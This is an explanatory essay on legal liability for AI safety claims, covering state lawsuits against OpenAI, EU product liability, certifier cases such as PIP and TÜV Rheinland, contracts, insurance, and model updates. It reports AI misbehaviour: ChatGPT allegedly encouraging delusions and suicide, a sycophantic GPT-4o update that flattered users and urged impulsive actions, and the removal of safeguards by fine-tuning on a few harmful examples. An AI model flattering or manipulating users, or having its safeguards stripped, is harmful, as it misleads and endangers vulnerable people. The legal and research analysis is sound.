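A company that had called its notes "highly accurate" might have attracted less attention, but that wording would not necessarily protect it in Texas now. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, explain that the attorney general reads the state's consumer protection law as covering old, obscure and subjective statements, even if no consumer relied on them or suffered harm. A court could reject that reading.

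### The states' case against "safe"

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about products that were in fact harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They emphasize children in particular.

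According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states argue that OpenAI created an impression of safety through many things, including its non-profit status, a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age rating of its app. The states also cite whistleblowers and other internal critics as evidence that the company should have known about the dangers. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

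OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer. It pointed to its parental controls and break reminders and offered to work with states on industry-wide policies. It also said ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over and that those under 18 need a parent's permission, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

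These suits are probably the best test so far of whether a company can be made to pay for a vague safety claim. Unlike the email company, the states generally don't have to show that a particular buyer relied on the claim. They still have to show that reasonable people would take it to mean something untrue. OpenAI could argue that nobody understands "safe" to mean that a product with hundreds of millions of users will never contribute to harm. The states would probably answer that parents did expect it not to coach a teenager towards suicide. That seems a fair reading of the word, but the states would have to prove that the product fell short of it.

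The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can demonstrate alignment with human values, a step that would go far beyond correcting an advertisement.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Pleading them together makes sense because the state could still win on the counts that don't require knowledge if it failed to prove that Altman knew a statement was false.

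### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, not on whether a statement about it was false. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product, and its explanatory recitals include AI systems and online services. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, which left products released that day under neither the new directive nor the 1985 one it replaces, until a correction in May 2026. If Example Models released V in the EU on December 1, the date of its declaration, the 1985 directive would still apply.

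Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help the email company. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover money that a victim sends to a fraudster, so it would not help most victims of phishing either.

Suppose instead that Example Models releases V in the EU in January 2027, inside its own consumer app, and the app deletes a user's family photos while sorting them. The user has to prove that the app was defective, that she lost the photos, and that the defect caused the loss. A product counts as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, a court considers how the supplier presented the product. This is one of the few situations where a vague statement is riskier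 for the supplier to have signed than a specific one. The 1% figure for phishing would be irrelevant, but "V is safe" could help the user, because it encouraged her to expect that the app would not destroy her files.

The user would not know what went wrong inside V. Under the European Union's directive, if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. That evidence could include the test reports in the file behind the declaration. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

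The court also presumes a defect in three other situations:

- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.
- Proof would be excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

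In the last situation, the court can also presume that the defect caused the damage. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A truthful declaration of conformity is useful evidence in such a case, but not a complete defence. A company escapes liability if the law required the feature that caused the harm, but showing that the product met a standard is not enough. A false declaration does not automatically prove a defect either. Example Models wrote Specification 7 itself, so failing to meet it would not breach a mandatory requirement. By contrast, a claimant who showed that a high-risk system did not meet the AI Act's safety requirements could benefit from the presumption of defectiveness.

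A company can be liable even if its declaration was honest. It can argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, but this test is objective, so it isn't enough that its own staff missed the problem. Member states may remove this defence in some cases. The company also cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, even if the user accepted a disclaimer.

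A claim over bad advice would be harder because, under the recitals, information is not a product. Example Models could argue that a wrong answer from V is only information, like a mistake in a book. The better view is probably that the model generating the advice is software and can be defective, but courts will have to decide.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people suing under national fault-based rules, including over harms that the product directive leaves out, such as discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October.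 Someone who is unfairly rejected by a CV sorter or loses money to a phishing message therefore has to rely on national law, with its ordinary burden of proof, or on other EU rules, such as those on data protection.

### Statements to investors

If Example Models repeats its claim when it raises money, securities law applies. Investors who sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5, which also covers private companies that sell shares, must prove a material misstatement, intent or recklessness, reliance, and a loss that the misstatement caused. An investor might find it hard to show that a phishing rate of 5% instead of 1% affected the price, unless a big contract depended on that rate.

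The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring some cases for carelessness alone. In January 2025 it charged Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders. The company had said the product eliminated the need for human order-taking, but most orders needed human help. The SEC did not fine the company, partly because of its poor finances.

"We believe V is safe" is an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. If Example Models had tested V only for phishing, "we believe V is safe" could be misleading even if its managers sincerely believed it.

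### Signed statements to the government

Lying to the US government carries much heavier penalties. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The Act's definition of "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not honest mistakes. Whistleblowers can sue under the Act and keep a share of the money recovered, which matters for AI because employees are often the only people who know how a test was done.

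In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold government agencies systems with security flaws while falsely claiming that its software followed ISO and NIST standards. Illumina did not admit liability, but the case is still a warning to AI suppliers because the alleged falsehood was essentially a claim of conformity.

The nearest precedent for a signed declaration about software is the secure software attestation. White House policies from 2022 and 2023 required federal agencies to obtain one from the makers of much of the software they used. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the common form in March 2024. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the form to confirm that the company followed listed practices, such as keeping its development environment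 secure and checking for vulnerabilities. The signer also promised to tell agencies if the statement stopped being true. The form included a warning that a wilfully false answer could be a crime.

These claims are about process, so a company could sign truthfully and still sell software with many vulnerabilities. Asking for more was probably not possible, because hardly any supplier could honestly sign that its software had none. A government that wanted declarations about AI models would face the same choice, but it could also ask for measured rates.

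In January 2026 the White House budget office rescinded the government-wide requirement for the form, calling the process unproven and burdensome. Agencies can still ask for the form if they think the risk justifies it. The criticism has some merit, because a signature shows only that someone was willing to sign. But unlike most suppliers' marketing pages, the form put a named person at legal risk for a false answer.

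### Fines under the AI laws

California's SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake after careful testing is not a violation. It probably doesn't cover either sentence about V, because ordinary phishing is far from its definition of a catastrophe. It might cover "V is safe" if readers took that claim to include the risk of a major cyberattack.

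Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine suppliers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. These include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. For suppliers of high-risk systems, misleading answers to national authorities or outside assessment bodies carry a lower maximum, generally 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. These rules concern what a company tells officials, so a wrong figure could lead to a fine if it appeared in a reply to the AI Office but not if it appeared only in an advertisement.

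For the largest developers, $1 million is a trivial amount, and the publicity would hurt more. Three per cent of turnover is not trivial.

### Why suppliers prefer to be vague

On most of these routes, the 1% sentence is easier to sue on because it gives the other side a fact, a test and a limit. Anyone suing over "safe" first has to establish what the word means. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Example Models to delete the number, which is probably one reason AI suppliers publish many scores but guarantee few of them. This is bad for buyers, because the most useful kind of claim also carries the most legal risk for the supplier.

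But the incentive is weaker than it looks, because specific conditions also protect the supplier by limiting what it has promised. If conditions C excluded jailbreaks, Example Models would have a good answer to a customer who complained about them. A supplier can also leave itself a margin, as chip makers do. If its tests support a limit of 1%, it could declare 2%, which is less impressive but much less likely to be wrong, and still far more informative than "safe".

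The law could do more to reward precise claims. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is a promising model. A wider rule might protect a supplier from penalties if it had planned its test in advance, kept all the results and corrected the claim promptly. Ferguson's approach would make a supplier that said only "safe" justify every reasonable interpretation of that word. Buyers should still get their money back when a specific promise is false, since they paid for what it described.

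Another approach makes liability depend less on what the supplier said. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December article on the federal bills. Under such a rule, a developer could not avoid liability by declaring nothing. A phishing message that a fraudster asked for might not count as unintended, but a break-in by an agent during testing probably would.

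## Liability of testers, downstream builders and insurers

The email company's writing assistant runs on version V, which complies with 5% of phishing requests instead of the declared 1%. Suppose a laboratory had repeated Example Models' test and confirmed the 1% figure because its grader missed most of the harmful answers. A fraudster uses the assistant to write a phishing message, and one of the email company's customers falls for it and loses $20,000.

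The fraudster owes her the money but will probably never pay. The table lists the other possible claims, roughly as US law would treat them.

| Who claims | From whom | Likely basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Email company | Contract or consumer protection law | The company's terms, and the fact that a criminal caused the loss |
| Customer | Example Models | Negligence | No contract, and a purely financial loss |
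| Customer | Laboratory | Negligence | The same, and she never saw the report |
| Email company | Example Models | Warranty or misrepresentation | Disclaimers and the cap on damages |
| Email company | Laboratory | Negligent misrepresentation | Whether the laboratory knew who would rely on its report |
| Example Models | Laboratory | Contract | The laboratory's own cap |

American courts are reluctant to let people sue for negligence over purely financial losses when they have no contract with the defendant. A customer who had been physically injured would have a better chance.

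She may also have trouble proving that the wrong figure mattered. If the fraudster asked V only once, a model that met the 1% limit would have complied a fifth as often, so there is an 80% chance that it would have refused him. But if he made 100 independent attempts, V would give him at least one message 99% of the time, and a conforming model would do so 63% of the time. The chance that a conforming model would have stopped him is then about 36%, and civil courts usually require more than 50%. The email company can more easily argue that it would have bought a different model if it had known the true rate.

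The laboratory's liability to the email company depends on who it expected to read the report. In many states, someone who carelessly supplies information for business use is liable for financial losses only to the limited group they meant to reach, or knew their client meant to reach. Courts have extended liability further for physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman had slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval, and a California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher.

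### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Much more litigation about a certifier's duty to third parties has taken place in Europe, over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Under the EU rules of the time, PIP issued its own declaration of conformity, but it first had to hire a *notified body*, an outside organisation designated by a government to carry out assessments. PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

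TÜV Rheinland's job was to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design file for the implants, and inspect PIP periodically to check that it was following the approved system. It approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design, which specified a silicone gel from the American manufacturer NuSil.

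From October 2002, the French manufacturer PIP filled many of its breast implants with an unapproved industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that month. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants were liable to rupture early, so health authorities advised women to have them removed. French courts later convicted PIP's managers of fraud. Gen Re's *Casualty Matters International* (2019) puts the number of potential claimants at more than 400,000 worldwide.

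TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, and always announced its visits in advance. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), TÜV Rheinland never consulted PIP's business records or ordered a check of the implants during that period. Before each inspection, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid the evidence of the unapproved gel.

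Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body, and it gave three answers:

- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records.
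- If there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
- The notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but national law decides whether patients can claim damages when it fails.

The second answer limits the first. TÜV Rheinland could decide how to inspect, but it could not ignore a warning sign.

### The German and French rulings

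Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled against Schmitt in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017). It accepted the lower court's finding that TÜV Rheinland had no reason for suspicion before she received her implants in December 2008. Her lawyers argued that the danger of the product, and the ease of swapping one silicone for another unnoticed, were warning enough. The judges disagreed because every device in the highest risk class poses an abstract danger. Her lawyers also pointed to a report by the French regulator, but they had filed it in the lower court without explaining its contents, and it was too late to explain them in the higher court.

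Three years later, a German health insurer had more success when it sought €50,287.15 from TÜV Rheinland for operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020) held that the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland did not protect patients, who had not known about the certifier's work. But it held that a claim in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) was possible, because the rules on medical devices exist to protect patients. The judges were concerned that if only the manufacturer could sue, a certifier would risk liability for being too strict but not for being careless. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether TÜV Rheinland had done anything wrong.

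French courts took longer to reach a consistent position. The Aix-en-Provence appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but France's highest civil court quashed that ruling. In January 2021, an appeal court in Versailles sided with the certifier. The following month, the Aix-en-Provence court announced the first appeal ruling to hold TÜV Rheinland liable, in a separate case (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). The Paris appeal court also found it liable that May, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

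The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case, which had more than 8,500 parties. The decisive evidence came from the criminal investigation. PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the purchasing database but had not added fake purchases of the approved gel. The records therefore showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it.

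TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department in their audits from November 2004, and some told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The French judges considered the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, and so would simply asking NuSil about its deliveries. The judges also held TÜV Rheinland's French sister company liable because it had taken part in the audits as a subcontractor.

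The legal rule was much the same in both countries, since the French judges also relied on the *Schmitt* decision. The difference was mostly in the evidence. The German judges in Schmitt's case had to work from a finding that there were no warning signs, while the French judges had the purchasing records. The French conclusion seems right on those records.

Compensation has been slower. The Cour de cassation quashed the part of the Aix ruling on damages and sent it to an appeal court in Lyon, because the Aix court had blamed the certifier for implants dating back to April 2001, before the fraud began. It also quashed the Versailles decision, which had rejected claims from more than 200 women living in Sweden, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The Paris court's summary on justice.fr (2021) gives provisional awards of €3,000 to €6,000 per woman. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay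 compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports an average of €16,555 for a group of 13 women, citing their lawyers. French rulings in January and June 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

### An AI assessor with limited access

The laboratory that tested V had a much smaller job than TÜV Rheinland had. If Example Models hired it to send V 300 requests and grade the answers, it probably had no duty to search the company's emails for contradictory results. No EU law requires an outside certifier for a general-purpose model, so the German argument from protective legislation would be hard to use. That argument would fit better where the AI Act requires a notified body, as for some biometric systems.

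Even with a narrow scope, the laboratory would have to notice evident problems in what it tested. Suppose the fingerprint of the model file did not match the one in the declaration, or some refusals contained standard text from a filter that was supposed to be off. Either would be a specific sign that something was wrong, like the missing gel. A careful laboratory would stop and get an explanation before confirming the result.

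A dishonest supplier could also easily copy PIP's trick by giving the laboratory's account a safer version of the model than everyone else gets. The laboratory could guard against this cheaply by repeating part of the test later through an ordinary customer account.

The rulings create one bad incentive. An assessor who sees few records will see few warning signs, so it may be safer for the assessor not to ask. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have wider access, which gives them more chances to miss something that looks obvious afterwards. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive not to ask by listing the records that every assessor must examine. Until they do, every assessor should publish a record of refused requests, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI.

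### Article 25 and the builder's duties

The email company's position differs from the laboratory's because it sells its own product. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that a product built on someone else's model creates two regulated objects. The model's supplier is responsible for the model, and the builder is responsible for the system. A writing assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so the email company would have few duties under the AI Act beyond transparency.

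A company that develops a CV sorter on V and sells it under its own name is the provider of a high-risk system from the start. Article 25 of the Act deals with companies that take over someone else's finished system. Such a company becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
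- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could fall under the last of these without changing any code. It would then have to assess the system and sign the declaration of conformity itself. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system.

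A company that trains V further on its own data may become the provider of a new model. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes the threshold for this as one of the Act's most significant grey areas.

Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate closely with the new provider, hand over the necessary information, and give the technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a supplier can avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its terms.

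Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. For a company that builds on V, this rule is probably more useful than the general duty to document models, because the agreement can cover whatever the product requires. Example Hiring, which makes the CV sorter, could ask for V's error rates on CVs, the test conditions and notice of any change. A small company may struggle to get such terms from a large supplier, and the Act protects trade secrets.

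Article 25 is among the high-risk rules that the EU postponed, so it does not apply yet. When it does, it will assign duties but will not determine who pays damages. A builder that has met all its duties can still lose money because the supplier's figure was wrong.

Teichmann argues that the law should allocate responsibility by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. On that basis, Example Models should bear most of the loss from the wrong figure, because it controlled the test and was best placed to find the mistake. The email company should bear some of the loss if it ignored obvious signs of abuse, such as an account that sent thousands of password requests. Contracts often divide the loss very differently.

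### Contracts that move the loss downstream

OpenAI's services agreement and Anthropic's commercial terms, as published in mid-2025, were similar on the main points. Both companies supplied their models "as is", disclaimed implied warranties, and generally capped damages at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. They also warned that outputs could be wrong and left it to the customer to check them.

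Both also promised to *indemnify* customers, which means defending them against certain claims and paying the resulting damages. The indemnity covered claims that the service infringed intellectual property, such as copyright in the training data, but not claims that the model had behaved dangerously. OpenAI's customers in turn indemnified OpenAI against claims about the applications they built. If the phishing victim sued OpenAI over such an application, the builder might therefore have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own.

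Suppose Example Models uses similar terms, the email company paid it $60,000 last year, and customers' losses come to $2 million. Even if the email company proves its whole claim, it recovers $60,000, or 3% of the loss.

These terms contrast sharply with the companies' public claims. At launch, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the best-aligned model in the world, and its system card reported that attacks using hidden instructions succeeded 8.5% of the time. Under the 2025 terms, a builder that measured a 20% success rate in its own product would have had no contractual promise to rely on. The same applies to the scores in Anthropic's system cards. System cards report typical values, so a builder should not treat them as part of what it has bought.

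A large customer can sometimes negotiate. The email company should ask for a warranty, a higher liability cap and the right to repeat the phishing test. If Example Models refuses all three, it may have little confidence in its own figure.

### Insurance exclusions and cover tied to tests

Gen Re points out that PIP's victims pursued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, partly because PIP had too little insurance. PIP's policy with Allianz covered only harm that occurred in France and its overseas territories. Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz* summarises a 2020 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice found that this limit was not indirect discrimination by nationality. Women in other countries therefore had even more reason to sue TÜV Rheinland. Gaps in AI suppliers' insurance could similarly push claims towards testers and builders.

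Many older business policies do not mention AI, so insurers and customers are left to argue about whether AI is covered. Insurers have begun to exclude it explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation.

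The email company would be more worried about its professional liability policy, which covers financial losses from faulty services. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for such policies and for directors' liability policies. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. In 2025, AIG and Great American also sought regulators' permission for AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

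The insurers' caution is understandable. An insurer can pay for one builder's mistake out of the other builders' premiums, but a fault in V could make every product built on it faulty and lead to thousands of claims at once.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, usually after a test. Munich Re has insured AI suppliers' performance guarantees since 2018, so a supplier can promise a level of performance and pass the cost of missing it to the insurer. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Armilla's example is a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1.

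Linking insurance to tests gives insurers a financial reason to check the supplier's claims. An insurer that accepts a bad test may have to pay for the resulting losses, while an assessor risks only a fee and a reputation. But a policy that pays only when a model gets worse may not cover an initial test result that was wrong. V complied with 5% of phishing requests from the start, so the insurer could refuse the claim on the ground that the original 1% figure was a mistake and V's performance never fell.

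Example Models could also lose its own insurance. In many US states, an insurer can cancel a policy because of a material misstatement in the application, sometimes even an innocent one. If the company gave the insurer the 1% figure, it might have no cover for the claims that the error led to.

EU law required notified bodies like TÜV Rheinland to carry liability insurance unless the state covered them, and the AI Act has a similar rule for its own notified bodies. No such rule applies to the laboratory that tested V, so the email company should ask what insurance the laboratory has before relying on its report.

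### Legal protection for certified developers

Some proposals would reward testing by giving AI developers some protection from lawsuits. A government would license private *independent verification organisations* to set standards for developers and check that they comply. Developers could choose whether to take part, and only those that passed would be protected. The idea draws on work on "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Fathom, an American nonprofit, has promoted it to state legislators.

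California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was the best-known early attempt to limit certified developers' liability. Its original version would have given them a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill did not become law that year. The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, takes nearly the opposite approach and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions.

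Supporters argue that legislators cannot write detailed technical rules fast enough, and that specialist organisations could update their standards much more often. Developers would also know in advance what counts as reasonable care, instead of finding out from a jury years later. Legal protection gives them a reason to accept checks they could otherwise refuse.

Critics object that this incentive takes a claim away from the injured person. Verifiers that compete for developers' business may also compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat apparently did when the plants chose and paid them. PIP held valid certificates throughout its fraud, and if the tests for the worst AI risks are still immature, a certificate may protect a developer without showing that its model is safe.

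In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full approval of a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocks most claims under state law that the device was unsafe. In 1996, the Court had refused the same protection to a device the FDA had cleared through a quicker procedure. A full review took the agency about 1,200 hours on average, and the quicker one about 20. Nobody has shown that a verifier could examine a general-purpose AI model as thoroughly as the FDA examines a pacemaker, so full immunity would be hard to justify.

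A weaker protection is more defensible. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to some data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. Under a similar law for AI, courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but only for the risks the verifier tested, and the injured person could still show otherwise. The presumption should lapse if the developer hid test results or changed the model.

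The verifier should also be liable for its own negligence and carry enough insurance to pay damages. Otherwise the phishing victim could lose her claim against Example Models because of a certificate and have no claim against the verifier that issued it. The verifier would also face the lopsided incentives that worried the Bundesgerichtshof, because developers could punish it for being strict but nobody could sue it for being careless.

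## When a change to a model ends its declaration

Suppose version V did meet its 1% limit when Example Models signed the declaration on December 1, 2026. By March the company may have retrained V, given it new instructions or moved it to cheaper servers, while customers still see the same name on the same service. Whether the declaration still holds depends on what changed, and customers often cannot find that out.

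### The four triggers in clause 10

Clause 10 of ISO/IEC 17050-1 requires the supplier to have procedures that keep the object conforming "as delivered or accepted". A shop delivers a charger once, but an online model has no single moment of delivery. ISO/IEC counts services as products, and a declaration for similar products delivered over a period covers each one as delivered. The most natural reading is probably that Example Models delivers V again with every answer and must keep it conforming for as long as it sells access.

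The supplier also needs procedures for re-evaluating the declaration after any of four events:

- **A change that significantly affects the design or specification.** Retraining V clearly qualifies. Smaller changes are open to argument, and one new line in V's instructions could matter more than a month of retraining.
- **A change in the standard.** If Example Models adds 500 requests to its bank and publishes a new edition of Specification 7, V still conforms to the November 2026 edition, which the declaration names. Customers would reasonably want to know how V does on the new one.
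- **A change in ownership or management, if relevant.** A buyer could take over Example Models and dismiss its safety staff without altering V's refusal rate. But it might be much less likely to catch the next bad update.
- **Information that the object may no longer conform.** The company might learn that its grader often missed harmful answers. Its clean run of 300 requests would then no longer support the 1% limit, although nothing about V had changed.

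After re-evaluation, the supplier can maintain, extend, reduce, suspend or withdraw the declaration. If Example Models replaces V, the declaration can remain true of the old file but doesn't cover what customers now use. If someone shows that V itself complies with 5% of the requests, the declaration is false and the company should withdraw it.

### Who makes the changes and who can see them

The table shows whether the declaration for V still applies after each of the main kinds of change. It is based on the rewritten Specification 7, under which the company tested V with its filters off, without jailbreaks, and at a stated level of reasoning effort.

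| Change | Who makes it | Who can see it | Does the declaration still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parameters | Example Models | Customers only if the company announces it | No, because the fingerprint no longer matches |
| System instructions, which a product adds to every conversation | Example Models or the builder of a product | Usually only whoever wrote them | Only if the company tested V with the same instructions |
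| Filters | Example Models or the builder | Users may notice more or fewer refusals | Yes, because the test left them out |
| Tools and memory | Example Models, the builder or the user | The builder, and users in part | Not for uses outside conditions C |
| Compression, which stores the parameters less precisely to save money | Whoever runs the model | Rarely anyone else | No, because the compressed file is a different file |
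| Routing, which sends some requests to another model | Whoever runs the service | Rarely anyone else | Only for the requests that reach V |
| Fine-tuning, which trains the model further | Customers | The customer, and Example Models if it hosts the result | No, because it covers only unmodified copies |
| New attacks or uses | Fraudsters and other users | Often nobody at first | Yes, but it may no longer describe the real risk |

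A fingerprint catches only the changes that alter the file, and most customers of an online service can't check it anyway.

### New parameters under an old name

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first results, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

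Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticised both measures. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without checking anything. The second test counted correct code as a failure if the model had put formatting marks around it. They argued that the study showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

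The researchers later added an equal number of non-primes, and on this balanced set accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing. The criticism was fair, but it matters less for a declaration than for a claim about ability, because a customer whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have had a broken product in June whether or not the model's ability had declined.

OpenAI made a more worrying change on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in tests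 before release, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. If Example Models updated V in the same way, its declaration would stop covering the service on the day of the update, whether or not the phishing rate had changed. The declaration would cover the service again once the company restored the original file.

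Outsiders can sometimes detect a change to a model by repeating a test. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's models respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In October 2025 they ran 14 conversations with GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers, and compared the results with an earlier benchmark's results for the same 14 opening prompts.

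In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's API name had not changed. The sample was small, but GPT-4o's results barely changed over the same period, which suggests that the test had not shifted. The October version was apparently much better for vulnerable users, but it would still need a new declaration, because a model that has improved in one respect may have changed in others.

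### Fine-tuning by customers

Many suppliers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning it on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the model's safeguards, though less.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured such effects while accounting more carefully for chance. Kaplan fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions, one with correct answers and the other with subtly harmful ones. The original model refused 87.1% of a set of harmful requests, the copy trained on correct answers refused 78.6%, and the copy trained on harmful answers refused 62.3%.

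The drop to 78.6% fits Qi's finding about harmless data but could be chance, because Kaplan used only 35 harmful requests. In the comparisons Kaplan reports, a set of that size could reliably detect only differences of at least 11 to 23 percentage points. A set that small would be nearly useless for checking V, because if fine-tuning raised V's compliance rate to 2%, double the limit, V would still refuse all 35 requests about half the time.

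A model can also stay under a low limit after a large relative increase. Kaplan cites tests by Dickson in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.07% of the time before fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.68% afterwards. If V's phishing rate rose tenfold in the same way, V would still pass the 1% limit, but a buyer would probably want to know about the increase.

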